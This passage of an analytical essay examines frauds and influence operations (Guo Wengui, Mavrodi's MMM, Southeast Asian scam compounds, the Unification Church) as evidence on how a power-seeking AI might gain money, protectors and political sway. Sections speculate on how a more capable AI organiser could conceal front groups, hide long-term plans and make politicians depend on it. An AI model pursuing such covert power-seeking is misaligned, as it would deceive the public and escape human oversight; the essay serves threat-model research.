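Guo, a property tycoon once thought to be among the richest people in China, left the country in 2014 during an anti-corruption campaign and settled in New York. From 2017 he spent hours at a time on YouTube describing the hidden wealth and private lives of China's leaders. Many of his claims were unverified, but they won him a large following among Chinese people abroad.

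On 4 June 2020, the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, Guo and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, announced the New Federal State of China from a yacht in front of the Statue of Liberty. They intended it to replace the Communist government. Guo bit his finger and stamped its manifesto with his blood.

He was also selling shares to the same audience. Between April and June 2020, more than 5,500 people bought hundreds of millions of dollars of stock in his company GTV Media, according to Caixin Global's *Fugitive Chinese Billionaire Guo Wengui Sentenced to 30 Years* (2026). Even if the total was only $200 million, the average buyer paid over $36,000. He promised his followers they would not lose money. Prosecutors say hundreds of thousands of people put a total of more than $1 billion into his ventures, which included a membership club and a digital currency.

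Yang (2025) joined one of the movement's online branches, known as "farms", and describes it in *The Curious Case of the Cyber-Based 'New Federal State of China'*. Applicants wrote an account of how they had suffered under the Communist Party and donated any amount. The branch had hundreds of members, and some claimed it had once had over 2,000. Volunteers worked in departments for finance, media and education, much like a state's ministries, but their main job was to spread the movement's messages on social media. The branch counted members' posts, shares and attendance at meetings, and those with high scores could buy the digital currency at the lowest price. Large investors became leaders.

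Guo also directed his followers against his critics. *Ants in a Web* (2021), a study by the social media analysis company Graphika, linked his network to disinformation and to real-world harassment campaigns. The targets included other opponents of the Communist Party, whom followers denounced as its agents. Yang writes that branch leaders broadcast some of these confrontations live, after a hired lawyer had worked out how far they could legally go. Prosecutors at Guo's trial said that when a court appointed a trustee to represent his creditors, followers protested outside the home of the trustee's children and at a school where one of them taught (Associated Press, *Self-exiled Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui convicted of defrauding followers*, 2024). While Mavrodi had asked his investors for a vote, Guo got continuing work from his followers, some of it unpleasant and unpaid.

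The FBI arrested Guo in March 2023. In July 2024 a jury convicted him on nine of 12 counts, including racketeering conspiracy. On 29 June 2026 Judge Analisa Torres sentenced him to 30 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $889 million. He has said he will appeal.

### Loyalty after the loss

Fraudsters can evidently keep the loyalty of many of their victims. Supporters packed the courtroom when Torres sentenced Guo and applauded him as he left, according to Michigan Public's *Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui gets 30 years in U.S. prison* (2026). In Russia, many investors blamed the government for MMM's collapse and hoped Mavrodi would revive the company.

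Much of the loyalty to Mavrodi was probably a bet on repayment. Investors whose shares had lost over 99% of their value had little more to lose, and the only person offering to restore that value said he could do it only if he won the election. Voting for him made sense even for investors who thought he was a crook. Such loyalty lasts as long as the hope of repayment, and the anger when he suspended the buybacks fits that explanation.

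Guo's followers had further reasons to stay. Yang found that members described their losses as a sacrifice for the cause, so losing money became proof of commitment. Leaving was also expensive. The branches expelled people who asked questions or merely seemed worn out, and those people forfeited their investments and rank. Members could not easily discuss their doubts, because anyone might accuse them of spying for the Communist Party. Followers imposed on each other terms that a lender or an employer would struggle to impose.

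Loyal investors are easier to see than the rest, though. A courtroom holds a few hundred people at most, and prosecutors counted hundreds of thousands of investors. Other victims wrote to Torres about lost savings, shame and relatives who had turned on them, and some testified against Guo at his trial. The two cases show that a fraud can produce thousands of followers as well as money, which is more than a bulk fraudster or a thief with a money mule gets. But nobody seems to have measured what share of either man's investors remained loyal, so the cases don't show that most victims become followers.

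### Swindler, dissident or double agent

Torres found that Guo had "preyed on those seeking to bring Democracy to China" and taken their money to live in luxury. Guo told her that he had come to America to destroy the Communist Party. His lawyer had argued at trial that he had founded a real democracy movement and would not have cheated its members for money.

The jury did not have to decide whether Guo's politics were sincere. A person can commit fraud and also want to overthrow a government, so the verdict that he deceived investors doesn't show that his politics were fake. His spending on a $37 million yacht, a 50,000-square-foot mansion and $36,000 mattresses is better evidence for the prosecution's view. It isn't conclusive, because many sincere politicians and most dictators have also liked luxury.

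Another judge had already tried to work out what Guo wanted. In late 2017 Guo hired a small Virginia firm, Strategic Vision, for $750,000 a month to investigate 15 people and find information that could damage the Communist Party. The deal soon collapsed, and in the resulting lawsuit the firm claimed that Guo had only pretended to oppose the party. Liman (2021), in *Eastern Profit Corporation Limited v. Strategic Vision US LLC*, weighed testimony and documents from both sides, including statements by Guo in the party's favour. Liman concluded that the court could not decide from the evidence whether Guo was "a dissident or a double agent". The firm had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, so the ruling does not mean that the two possibilities were equally likely.

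The research contract shows why Guo's aim is so hard to determine. A dissident would want damaging files on party officials. But one of Guo's helpers believed he needed such files to keep up his image as a whistleblower, and that image brought in the investors, so a swindler would have bought the files too. Either a dissident or a swindler would also have had reason to announce a government-in-waiting, ally with Bannon and attack rivals. Conduct helps distinguish two aims only when it is more likely under one than the other, and a swindler who raises money by promising a revolution has to do much of what a revolutionary does.

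The difficulty seems smaller with Mavrodi because he admitted his motive, though his account changed. In 1994 he said that he had run for office only to escape prison, but in 1995 he denied that his freedom was the main reason and compared himself to a commander fighting for his shareholders. In 2012, after launching a new pyramid, he founded another party. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that its aim was a "world financial apocalypse", and delegates from almost 50 Russian regions came to its congress. The party may have been publicity for the pyramid, or he may have partly meant what he said.

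This makes it hard to exclude profit-seekers from the reference class. If observers can't tell what a man wanted even after a trial, they are likely to judge him by how he ended up. Guo looks like a swindler in prison, but he would have looked like a revolutionary who raised money dishonestly if he had ended up in a Chinese government. A fairer rule would judge people by what they did, and count anyone who stood for office, founded a party or organised followers against a government as having tried for some power. Both men would then count as attempts in the earlier probability test, although two failures are weak evidence.

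### What the two men lacked

Mavrodi held one seat out of 450 and had no plan for using it. An ambitious deputy could have attended, traded votes and built a faction. Mavrodi's lack of interest supports the objection, since a power-seeker would not have wasted the seat. The commission's refusal to register his party is harder to explain by his motives. It objected to the offer of faster compensation, which was what connected his investors to his party, and it would presumably have objected to the same offer from a more dedicated politician.

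Guo had money, celebrity allies and a disciplined following, but he had no army or territory, and apparently hardly anyone with authority inside China would act for him. His followers could post messages and buy shares but not give orders to a Chinese police force. Yang adds that Guo never assembled a competent team and that his branches split into quarrelling factions. The Tibetan parliament-in-exile rejected his offer to work together.

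He was also impatient. Strategic Vision had proposed a three-year programme to make him a statesman, with a foundation, a residence in Washington and a growing network of contacts. Guo said he wanted information immediately. His side cancelled the research contract after seven weeks, when the firm had missed its first monthly report. A more patient agent might have got further with the same money, at least in Washington. But friends there did not save Guo from prosecution. He had joined Trump's golf club at Mar-a-Lago and appeared with several of Trump's associates, but in 2026, with Trump back in the White House, federal prosecutors still asked for a sentence of at least 30 years.

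One MMM organiser later ruled a territory. Denis Pushilin became a leading figure in Mavrodi's revived scheme in Ukraine and ran for the Ukrainian parliament in December 2013, winning 0.08% of the vote. Five months later he was the nominal head of state of the Donetsk People's Republic in eastern Ukraine. He resigned that July but returned as its leader in 2018. His years in MMM may have taught him how to recruit people, but they had brought him almost no votes, and armed separatists had set up the republic with Russian support.

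## The scam compounds of Southeast Asia: wealth, organisation and protection

Police eventually arrested both Mavrodi and Guo Wengui. For about a decade, however, officials and armed groups in parts of Southeast Asia protected fraudsters who grew rich in large guarded sites known as scam compounds. Like ordinary scammers, these fraudsters wanted money, but they were much better organised than email spammers and had little reason to fear arrest. In those two respects, they resemble a power-seeking AI more closely.

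### How a compound works

In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), alleges that he secretly ran at least ten compounds behind a property, banking and tourism business. Prince Group calls the accusations baseless, according to 楊's *柬埔寨詐騙集團『太子集團』高層在日落網！揭露產業級暗黑商業版圖* (2026), and no court has ruled on them. The claims about the company below are therefore allegations, although researchers describe similar compounds elsewhere in the region.

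Thousands of migrants travelled to Cambodia for what they believed were ordinary jobs. They ended up in dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire, where guards and managers forced them to defraud strangers. In *Digital Crime, Dirty Money and the State*, a study of Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, Loughlin (2026) writes that some workers elsewhere in the industry come voluntarily because they are desperate for money.

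The compounds mainly run a fraud known as "pig butchering", named for the way the fraudster fattens up the victim before the theft. A worker using a false identity messages the victim, often pretending to have the wrong number, and keeps chatting for days, weeks or months. Once the victim trusts the worker, the worker suggests investing in cryptocurrency. The victim pays in through a fake trading site, which shows growing profits and even allows small withdrawals. Anyone who tries to take out a large sum must first pay invented taxes and fees. When there is no more money to extract, the worker disappears.

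Prince Group allegedly ran its scams like a factory. One of Chen's ledgers listed which rooms at one site handled which fraud, with separate teams for Chinese, Taiwanese, Vietnamese, Russian and Western victims. Two facilities used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts. Staff guidance recommended profile photos of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would look real.

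The long conversations are worthwhile because scammers can take so much from each victim. A network in Brooklyn that worked for one compound allegedly took more than $18 million from over 250 people, roughly $70,000 each. By Herley's rule, a 1% chance of getting $70,000 justifies spending up to $700 on a conversation. Forced labour keeps the cost of each conversation down, and AI systems could lower it further. Researchers have already tested them as operators of romance fraud.

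The scammers also collected money more easily than thieves who depend on money mules. The Brooklyn network opened bank accounts in the names of shell companies, and victims wired their savings to these accounts, believing they were investing. Professional launderers exchanged stolen cryptocurrency for cash and used the cash to buy clean cryptocurrency. Prince Group also mixed its takings with new bitcoin from its own mining operation, which was for a time the sixth largest in the world. Payroll records at its gambling business included a reminder to pay wages with clean money.

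Companies coordinated less with each other than they did internally. Prince Group allegedly used violence to keep its lead over other scam operators, and Loughlin describes much of the industry as decentralised and opportunistic. Prince Group's own staff were not always loyal either. According to the indictment, an associate told Chen in 2024 that a finance employee had run off with company funds.

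### How much the industry earns

Nobody has reliable figures for the industry's income. The best-known estimates measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $40 billion in 2023 | The industry's total revenue, in a United Nations estimate | Criminals and governments both hide the data |
| Over $30 million a day in 2018 | Prince Group's income from scams and related crimes | It comes from a boast by an alleged accomplice four years later |
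| Over $5.8 billion in 2024 | Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI | Many victims never report their losses, and some of the fraud has no link to compounds |
| About $15 billion in October 2025 | Bitcoin that the US government says came from Chen's crimes | Most of the value comes from a rise in the price of bitcoin |

The accomplice's boast implies about $11 billion a year. That would be more than a quarter of the UN's estimate for the whole industry five years later, so either Prince Group was enormous or the accomplice exaggerated. The $15 billion, from the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, is a poor guide to income because Chen allegedly held these 127,271 bitcoin by about 2020, when the price was still below $30,000 and they were worth less than $4 billion.

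Even so, the industry earned enough to matter to a government. The UN figure is close to Cambodia's annual economic output, although the industry is spread over several countries.

### Protection in Cambodia

Loughlin argues that if a scam compound stays open for years, the likely reason is that powerful people want it open. A compound is a large building with guards at the gate, so ordinary police officers could close it without special technology. His main finding is that whoever already holds political authority in a territory decides which scammers may work there and what they must pay. He disagrees, at least about scams, with the many experts who think organised crime flourishes where states are weak.

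The Cambodian People's Party has governed in various forms since 1979, with the support of a small circle of tycoons. The party gives them contracts, land and protection, and in return they fund its campaigns and support military units. They profited from timber in the 1990s and from land in the 2000s. Chinese money then arrived for casinos and online gambling. When Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019 and the pandemic kept tourists away, some operators turned to fraud, using the buildings, payment systems and customer data they already had.

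Foreign criminals obtained Cambodian citizenship, often through large payments to the state, and donors of at least $500,000 could receive the honorary title of *oknha*. Chen became a citizen in 2014 and later advised senior party leaders. 楊 names them as Hun Sen, the former prime minister, and his son Hun Manet, the current prime minister.

The indictment alleges that one of Chen's ledgers tracked hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases. The purchases included a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of a foreign government. Another official received watches worth millions and helped Chen get a diplomatic passport, which Chen used to enter the United States in 2023. His executives allegedly paid for advance notice of police raids, and he boasted of a similar arrangement with China's Ministry of State Security. One accomplice told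 a Chinese law enforcement official to have police rob businesses and then sell them protection in Prince Group's name.

If these allegations are true, Chen could sometimes use the power of a state. But he mostly bought permission to keep running his business, and neither the indictment nor Loughlin describes him setting government policy. He also spent heavily on private jets, holiday homes and a Picasso, which an agent that cared only about power would be unlikely to do.

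### A militia with its own income

Scam money had a larger political effect in Myanmar, where the army shares control of the borderlands with many militias and rebel groups. The Karen Border Guard Force, formed in 2010 from former rebels, was officially under the army's command. It joined with Chinese investors, including the casino owner She Zhijiang, to build Shwe Kokko, a town near the Thai border. Armed guards protected the compounds there, and thousands of trafficked workers staffed them.

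The income made the militia less dependent on the army. The militia used the money to recruit more fighters, buy its own weapons and hand out favours. In 2020 and 2021, while the civilian government and the army were both investigating Shwe Kokko, the authorities pressed the militia's leaders to step down. They agreed, but withdrew their resignations after negotiating with the army. In 2024 the militia renamed itself the Karen National Army and declared itself neutral, although it still sometimes cooperated with the army.

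According to a report that Loughlin cites by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, the militia keeps about 30% of the profits from businesses in Shwe Kokko, and She's company, Yatai, takes the other 70%. The militia's share is an estimated $192 million a year, which implies total profits of about $640 million. The militia passes between 10% and 50% of its share to the army, or $19 million to $96 million. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the arrangement. Even if it gave the army half, the militia would have almost $100 million a year left.

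Yatai made more than twice as much money as the militia, but the militia had the soldiers. Police arrested She Zhijiang in Thailand, and his wealth and Cambodian passport did not keep him out of jail. The army was receiving money from the militia even as the militia became harder for it to control.

### A casino zone and a town hall

Zhao Wei may have come closer to ruling than any other businessman in Loughlin's study. His company, Kings Romans Group, operates the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in northern Laos, and Loughlin calls him the zone's de facto ruler. The United States has sanctioned Zhao as a transnational criminal, but the Lao government gave him a medal in December 2024, officially for his financial support of the local police. He probably has more authority than Chen ever had, but it covers only one zone, and he holds it because a one-party state chose to delegate it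 to him.

In the Philippines, scammers often used the licences of online gambling companies as cover. The national gambling agency issued most of these licences and collected a 5% tax, but a company also needed a business permit from the mayor and needed the local police to leave it alone.

Alice Guo was one such mayor. Bamban, a town north of Manila, elected her in 2022. In March 2024 police raided a compound near her town hall and found hundreds of workers. Guo had been a part-owner of the company behind the site, though she said she had sold her share before the election. She gave senators vague answers about her childhood, and investigators then matched her fingerprints to those of a Chinese citizen called Guo Hua Ping. She fled the country, and Indonesian police caught her that September.

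In 2025 a Manila court ruled that Guo was a Chinese citizen and had never been eligible for office. Another court later sentenced her to life in prison for human trafficking. Some senators also suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which she denied. Guo had a stake in a compound and for about two years held an office that could protect it. Her trafficking conviction does not prove that she worked for Chinese intelligence or that scam money won her the election.

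National investigators had bypassed the local police when they raided Bamban and other towns. The scandal grew, politicians competed to expose it, and in July 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. banned the whole offshore gambling industry. Smaller scam operations have continued.

### How the protection ended

The first large group of compounds to fall was in Kokang, a part of Myanmar on the Chinese border. A militia under the Myanmar army's command had licensed Chinese-led gangs to run scams there. In late 2023 an alliance of three armed groups launched what it called a campaign against fraud. One of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, also wanted to recover territory it had lost to a breakaway faction. Loughlin writes that China's support for some armed groups appears to have been partly due to their efforts to shut down scams. China had reason to act because its citizens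 were among the most frequent victims of both the fraud and the trafficking.

Cambodia resisted pressure to act for longer. Its police briefly cracked down in 2022, but scam operators reportedly received warnings beforehand, and people linked to the business kept their posts and honours. In October 2025, the United States and Britain sanctioned Chen and Prince Group on the day the American indictment became public. Less than three months later, Cambodia arrested Chen, cancelled his citizenship and sent him to China. Several countries wanted him, and Loughlin thinks Cambodia probably chose China because of pressure from Beijing.

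Chen is still awaiting trial. Chinese authorities formally arrested him on 6 July 2026, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). Prosecutors also added intentional injury to the suspected offences, which could lead to a death sentence. They suspect him of fraud and of running casinos too, according to Caixin's *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026). In October, liquidators appointed by a British Virgin Islands court listed 30 offshore companies linked to him. Caixin's *独家｜太子集团联合临时清算人：中国受害者或可申报债权* (2026) reported that Chinese victims may be able to claim against these companies if there is enough money.

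Representatives of Chen and of LuBian, his mining business, state in court filings that hackers broke into LuBian in December 2020. The seized bitcoin then lay untouched until June 2024, when somebody moved it to new wallets, according to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. The public learned only in October 2025 that the US government had the coins. The government argues in court that it may keep them, but has not yet explained how it got them. Elkus imagined a power-seeking AI that loses its money to swindlers. If the filings are right, something similar happened to Chen, an alleged swindler, who lost a fortune to thieves years before any government charged him.

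Cambodia says it has since dismantled much of the industry. According to official figures in Xinhua's *Cambodia raids 737 online scam sites in one-year nationwide crackdown* (2026), its authorities raided 737 scam sites between June 2025 and June 2026, including 72 of the country's 195 licensed casinos, and deported more than 21,000 foreigners. Deccan Chronicle's *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations* (2026) reports that the authorities had arrested nearly 30,000 suspects by August, but only 15 were high-ranking officials or law enforcement officers. That is a small number given the years of high-level protection that Loughlin describes.

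Amnesty International counted 86 compounds operating in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, 2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). In September an official said that Cambodia had eradicated the large compounds. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the government has not published a full list of the places it raided (CNA, *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness*, 2026). Amnesty and the government may also be counting different things, since some large compounds have split into smaller sites in residential areas.

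### Did the scammers gain power?

The compounds support the claim that fear of prosecution helps keep scammers small. When officials stopped enforcing the law, some fraudsters built organisations with thousands of workers, and a few gained titles, passports or a zone to run. They gained this power while still mainly wanting money, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. On this reading, scammers turn money into power when they aren't prosecuted.

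But the money may have mostly strengthened people who were already powerful. Cambodia's ruling party had taken a share of timber and land deals long before it took a share of the money from fraud, and it stayed in charge. Loughlin thinks the party turned against the scams when they started to cost it more than they brought in, as sanctions spread and the country's reputation scared off tourists and investors. Chen allegedly paid officials in more than one country to prevent his arrest, but they still let him go to prison.

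Loughlin's finding that existing authority mediates scams favours this second reading, but he also argues that scam revenue can create new centres of wealth and armed force. The Karen militia is the best example. Its commanders could refuse to resign, whereas Chen could not prevent his deportation. But the commanders had fighters and territory before the first compound opened, and scam money added to both. Neither Chen nor She started with an army of his own, and neither seems to have acquired one.

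In Kokang, the scammers had a militia behind them, but a stronger force drove both out. In all four countries, the scammers' protectors had rivals or more powerful neighbours. Much of the pressure in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar came from China, while in the Philippines it came largely from other politicians. A power-seeking AI that bought protection from people in similar positions could lose it in the same way. We can learn much less from these cases about an AI whose protector is the strongest state and has no serious rivals at home.

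They are also weak evidence about direct attempts to take over a government, because there is no sign that Chen made one. His failure to keep his protectors is better evidence, since he had a strong motive, enormous wealth and about ten years to try, and a power-seeking AI working through people would need protectors too. Still, he may have gone about it badly. Once bribes are no longer worth the trouble, a protector can give up someone who supplies nothing else, but it would be harder to give up someone who ran the protector's communications or finances.

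The best-known bosses are also a biased sample, because arrests and sanctions made them famous. A more careful fraudster might have moved the profits into hotels and banks and would now look like any other tycoon. Cambodian citizenship and a change of name can make such a person hard to trace. Loughlin reports that public investigations have linked scam sites to properties and companies belonging to some of Cambodia's most powerful tycoons. These men made their fortunes in logging and land before the scams began, which supports the second reading, but the record would not include any newcomers who quietly joined them.

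## The Unification Church: decades of fundraising and political work

The Unification Church has had far longer than the bosses of the scam compounds, who had about ten years and mostly wanted money. Its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, told his followers that he wanted to change how the world is governed. He started the movement in Seoul in 1954 and led it until he died in 2012, when his widow, Hak Ja Han, took over. Its Japanese branch became a religious corporation in 1964. The movement now calls itself the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification. Because it worked towards distant goals under a single leadership for some sixty years, its history is a test of whether a longer horizon and better coordination bring a deceptive organisation closer to power.

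### What the Fraser report found

In 1977 the US House Subcommittee on International Organizations, led by the Minnesota Democrat Donald Fraser, began a full investigation of South Korean attempts to buy influence in Washington. Its staff conducted 1,563 interviews. *Investigation of Korean-American Relations* (1978), usually called the Fraser report, has a long chapter on Moon.

The subcommittee treated Moon's churches, foundations and companies as one organisation because people and money moved freely among them. It concluded that one of his goals was a world government, run by him and his followers, that would abolish the separation of church and state. Much of the evidence came from his speeches to members. In one he named seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and said that manipulating them would be enough to "get hold of the whole world". In another he said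 that science conferences would win over professors, who would influence their governments, and that the movement would then approach legislators directly.

Front organisations did much of this work. The Korean Cultural and Freedom Foundation was founded in 1964, with a retired American admiral as its first president. It sponsored a children's dance troupe that Moon had founded, but many of its supporters did not learn of its connection to Moon until 1976.

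The movement came closest to controlling an American institution when the Diplomat National Bank opened in Washington in December 1975. No one could own more than 5% of the bank's stock, but Moon's aide Bo Hi Pak gave 13 church members $738,000 in cash, and they bought shares in their own names. With other purchases, people connected to the movement held about 53% of the bank's $2.4 million in capital. A group of loyal members could thus get around a rule that would have stopped a single buyer. Bad publicity interrupted the plan within months, and in 1977 the financial regulator charged Pak and the bank with securities violations.

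Pak had answered the subcommittee in March 1978, before its final report, in a statement that appears in Strait's *Col. Bo Hi Pak Responds to the US Congress's Fraser Committee Charges*. He said he wanted only to serve God, Korea and America. He was especially angry that the subcommittee had released an intelligence report according to which a director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) founded the church in 1961. Pak pointed out that the church dated from 1954, and the subcommittee gave the same year for the movement in its final report. Neil Salonen, the president of the American church, called the KCIA charge "very offensive" in comments to Christianity Today. The movement also announced a $30 million lawsuit against Fraser and his investigators, according to a page by Ikeda (2019) on its American website.

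The movement's spokesmen answered the larger charge by saying that its goals were religious and that its political and business activities served those goals. Many religions hope for a kingdom of God on earth, which is not the same as planning to take over a government. The disguised share purchases are harder to explain in religious terms. So the movement probably sought worldly power, though perhaps less methodically than the speeches suggest.

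Moon never testified. While Fraser was preparing a subpoena, Moon flew to London under a false name, according to MinnPost (2012). Fraser lost a Senate primary that year after church members had demonstrated against him, and Moon said God had caused the defeat. But Fraser had also angered voters in northern Minnesota by trying to restrict motorboats in a wilderness area.

### How the movement raised money in Japan

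Money from Japan paid for much of the movement's work abroad. Between December 1975 and March 1977, one of the movement's American bank accounts received more than $7 million, over $6 million of it from Japan.

The Tokyo High Court's decision on the church's dissolution (2026) summarises the case later made by Japan's education ministry, which oversees religious corporations. According to the ministry, members approached people without mentioning the church and taught them about original sin before they could decide whether they wanted to study its doctrine. Members then told people that they had to give up their own or their family's property to be free of sin. Others warned people that their ancestors' misdeeds would bring disaster on the whole family unless they donated or bought certain goods. In one case from 2007 to 2009, two members stopped passers-by in the street, took them to a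 company's office and pressed them to buy personal seals, which many Japanese people use in place of a signature. A court convicted both members and the company.

Hiding the church's name at first makes sense in Herley's model of fraud, where someone who gains a lot from each success should begin with a plausible approach. The ministry counted at least 1,559 victims, who lost about ¥20.4 billion between roughly 1980 and 2023. That is an average of ¥13 million each, or about $87,000 at 150 yen to the dollar.

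A network of lawyers that has helped victims since 1987 reported a much higher total of about 34,500 complaints and ¥123.7 billion in losses up to 2021, including complaints to public consumer centres. The network counted what people said they had lost, whereas the ministry relied on judgments and settlements. Neither total includes people who gave too much and never complained, and loyal victims, like many of Guo Wengui's investors, rarely complain.

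Japanese courts began ordering the church to pay damages for its members' conduct in 1994. In 2009, after police searched the seal company, the church told its local leaders not to link donations to ancestors and to consider what members could afford. The church argues that these measures worked. By its count, courts have found unlawful conduct in only two cases since then, and the last donation in those cases was made in 2014. The ministry called the measures ineffective. The church also denies that its members hid their identity or frightened people into giving, and says a separate association of believers was responsible for the conduct at issue in past lawsuits.

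### Volunteers, votes and the 2022 survey

The movement was fiercely anti-communist, which gave it common ground with Japan's conservatives. It founded an anti-communist federation in 1968, and in 1978 the House subcommittee reported that Moon's followers in Japan openly took part in election campaigns. Their help was valuable because Japanese law forbids candidates to pay most campaign workers, and members could make calls and hand out leaflets without pay.

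The church's members could also vote as a bloc. Yoshiyuki Inoue, a former secretary to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, ran for the upper house in 2019 and lost with about 88,000 personal votes. In 2022, with the movement's support, he won a seat with about 165,000. Even if the movement supplied all 77,000 extra votes, they were only about 0.15% of the votes cast in the nationwide contest. A bloc of that size can decide which of a party's candidates get in, but not which party governs.

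In September 2022 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a survey of its 379 members of parliament. Some contact with the movement or its affiliates was reported by 179 of them, and the party named 121 whose ties went further, such as attending events or accepting donations. Seventeen had used the movement's volunteers in elections, but only two had asked for or received organised election support. The survey relied on politicians' own answers, so it could have missed hidden ties, and the 179 include members whose contact was as slight as a congratulatory telegram.

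The movement's leaders have described its members' politics as a private matter. Salonen did so in the 1970s, and Tomihiro Tanaka, then head of the Japanese church, said in 2022 that the church did not support any particular party as an organisation. But Allen Tate Wood, who had led the movement's political arm in the United States, told the House subcommittee that when some members objected to political work, others treated their objections as disobedience to God.

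### After the killing of Shinzo Abe

On 8 July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami shot and killed Abe at a campaign event. He told police that his mother's donations to the church had bankrupted the family and that he believed Abe was close to the church. She had reportedly given at least ¥100 million. The year before, Abe had sent a video message to a conference held by one of the movement's affiliates.

The government questioned the church seven times over the following year, and in October 2023 it asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church. The court ordered the dissolution in March 2025, citing losses of about ¥20.4 billion to more than 1,500 people. The church appealed, arguing that a civil wrong is not the kind of legal violation the statute requires, that donations were a private matter among believers, and that seeking them is a normal part of religion. The High Court rejected the appeal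 in March 2026, and the order took effect.

The Supreme Court dismissed the church's last appeal against dissolution on 22 June 2026. The court found that the organised pursuit of large donations over many years had seriously harmed the public interest, and that dissolving the church did not violate religious freedom, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). Liquidators are now using the church's assets to repay victims, though believers may still meet and worship. One current member told the Shimotsuke Shimbun (2026), a regional newspaper, that the decision was frustrating and sad, while a former member was relieved.

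The movement has also lost ground in South Korea. On 31 August 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Han to two years in prison for her involvement in giving a necklace and a Chanel bag to the wife of Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, and 100 million won (about $70,000) to a politician close to him. The church had sought favours from Yoon's administration, according to The Korea Times' *Unification Church leader sentenced to 2-year prison term in bribery case* (2026). The church said it could not accept the ruling. Prosecutors, who had asked for 13 years, also appealed (The Korea Times, *Special counsel appeals Unification Church leader's sentence in bribery case*, 2026). Han attended the first appeal hearing on 13 October (Park, *Unification Church leader attends first appeal hearing*, 2026).

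### Access, influence and control

The movement might have gained access to politicians, influence over them, or control of them. It had access if a politician would meet its members and listen. It had influence if the politician sometimes decided differently because of it. It had control if it got the decision it wanted even when the politician preferred another and had good reason to refuse. Control is easiest to see when the two sides' interests conflict.

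The movement had plenty of access to American politicians. Its publications carried photographs of Moon with Dwight Eisenhower, Richard Nixon and others. He founded a newspaper, The Washington Times, in 1982.

The church's influence on policy is harder to establish. Before elections in 2021 and 2022, an affiliate asked some LDP candidates to sign a list of policies that included amending the constitution and caution about same-sex marriage. Many LDP conservatives already held these views, so their agreement is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The church more plausibly benefited from the government leaving it alone. Almost thirty years passed between the first judgment against the church and the government's request to dissolve it, and in 2015 officials let it change its name after discouraging the same change in 1997. The minister responsible in 2015 denied intervening. Officials had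 also long doubted that civil judgments were enough to justify dissolution, which may explain the delay even if the church received no favours.

The movement did not control the LDP. Within two months of Abe's death, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said the party would cut its ties with the church. Almost half of the party's members of parliament had reported some contact with the church, yet the LDP-led government then asked the courts to dissolve it.

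This happened partly because the movement was too small to win power by itself. Salonen claimed 7,000 full-time members in the United States in 1977, and former members thought his figures were too high. In South Korea, which Moon wanted as the centre of his world order, many of the people whom the subcommittee's staff interviewed had not heard of him before the 1970s. The movement therefore depended on politicians with voters of their own, who, like the patrons of the scam compounds, could drop it once it became a burden. In South Korea, its ally Yoon lost office first, in April 2025, after declaring martial law, and Han was arrested that September.

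The movement's fundraising caused much of the public hostility that made it a burden to its political allies. Donations paid for newspapers and conferences, but they also impoverished families and led to decades of lawsuits. A son of one of those families killed Shinzo Abe, the movement's best-known political ally. Taking more money from each follower paid for more political access but made that access easier to lose.

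### Would a better organiser have done more?

One could reply that Moon was not very good at seeking power. He announced that everyone would one day speak Korean, and he described his plans in speeches that Congress later quoted. A more capable organiser, human or AI, could raise money without frightening people about their ancestors, keep its long-term plans secret and conceal its front groups better. An AI could also talk with every recruit individually. Much of the public hostility was therefore avoidable, and Moon's record probably understates what someone could achieve in sixty years.

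Size would still be a problem. The LDP won about 18 million votes in the nationwide contest of 2022, over 200 times the most that the movement can have added to Inoue's total. An organiser might bypass voters by making politicians depend on it. Seventeen members of parliament can find other volunteers, but a party that relied on one organisation for most of its campaign work could not easily cut ties with it. Rivals and journalists would have many chances to notice such an organisation as it grew, as they did when the movement bought into a bank. They might still miss it if they took it for an ordinary supplier, much as the admiral and his colleagues lent their names to Moon's foundation for years without knowing whom they were helping.

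Sixty years may also be too short, since Christianity took almost three centuries to convert a Roman emperor. But few organisations keep the same goals for that long, and the Unification Church began to break up within a generation, with two of Moon's sons leading rival groups after he died. An AI system would not die of old age, but its developers might replace it within months, and its work would continue steadily for sixty years only if its successors shared its goals.

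## Russian influence campaigns: political aims without fear of arrest

The Unification Church had to raise its own money, and its methods turned the Japanese public against it. A government can fund influence campaigns abroad from taxes, keep them going for years and direct them centrally. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so operators who stay there have little to fear from foreign courts. Of the four differences between ordinary propagandists and a power-seeking AI, the main one left is the aim. A defender of the objection can still argue that these campaigns achieved little because their sponsors had modest aims, such as winning a few more votes for one candidate.

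### The Internet Research Agency

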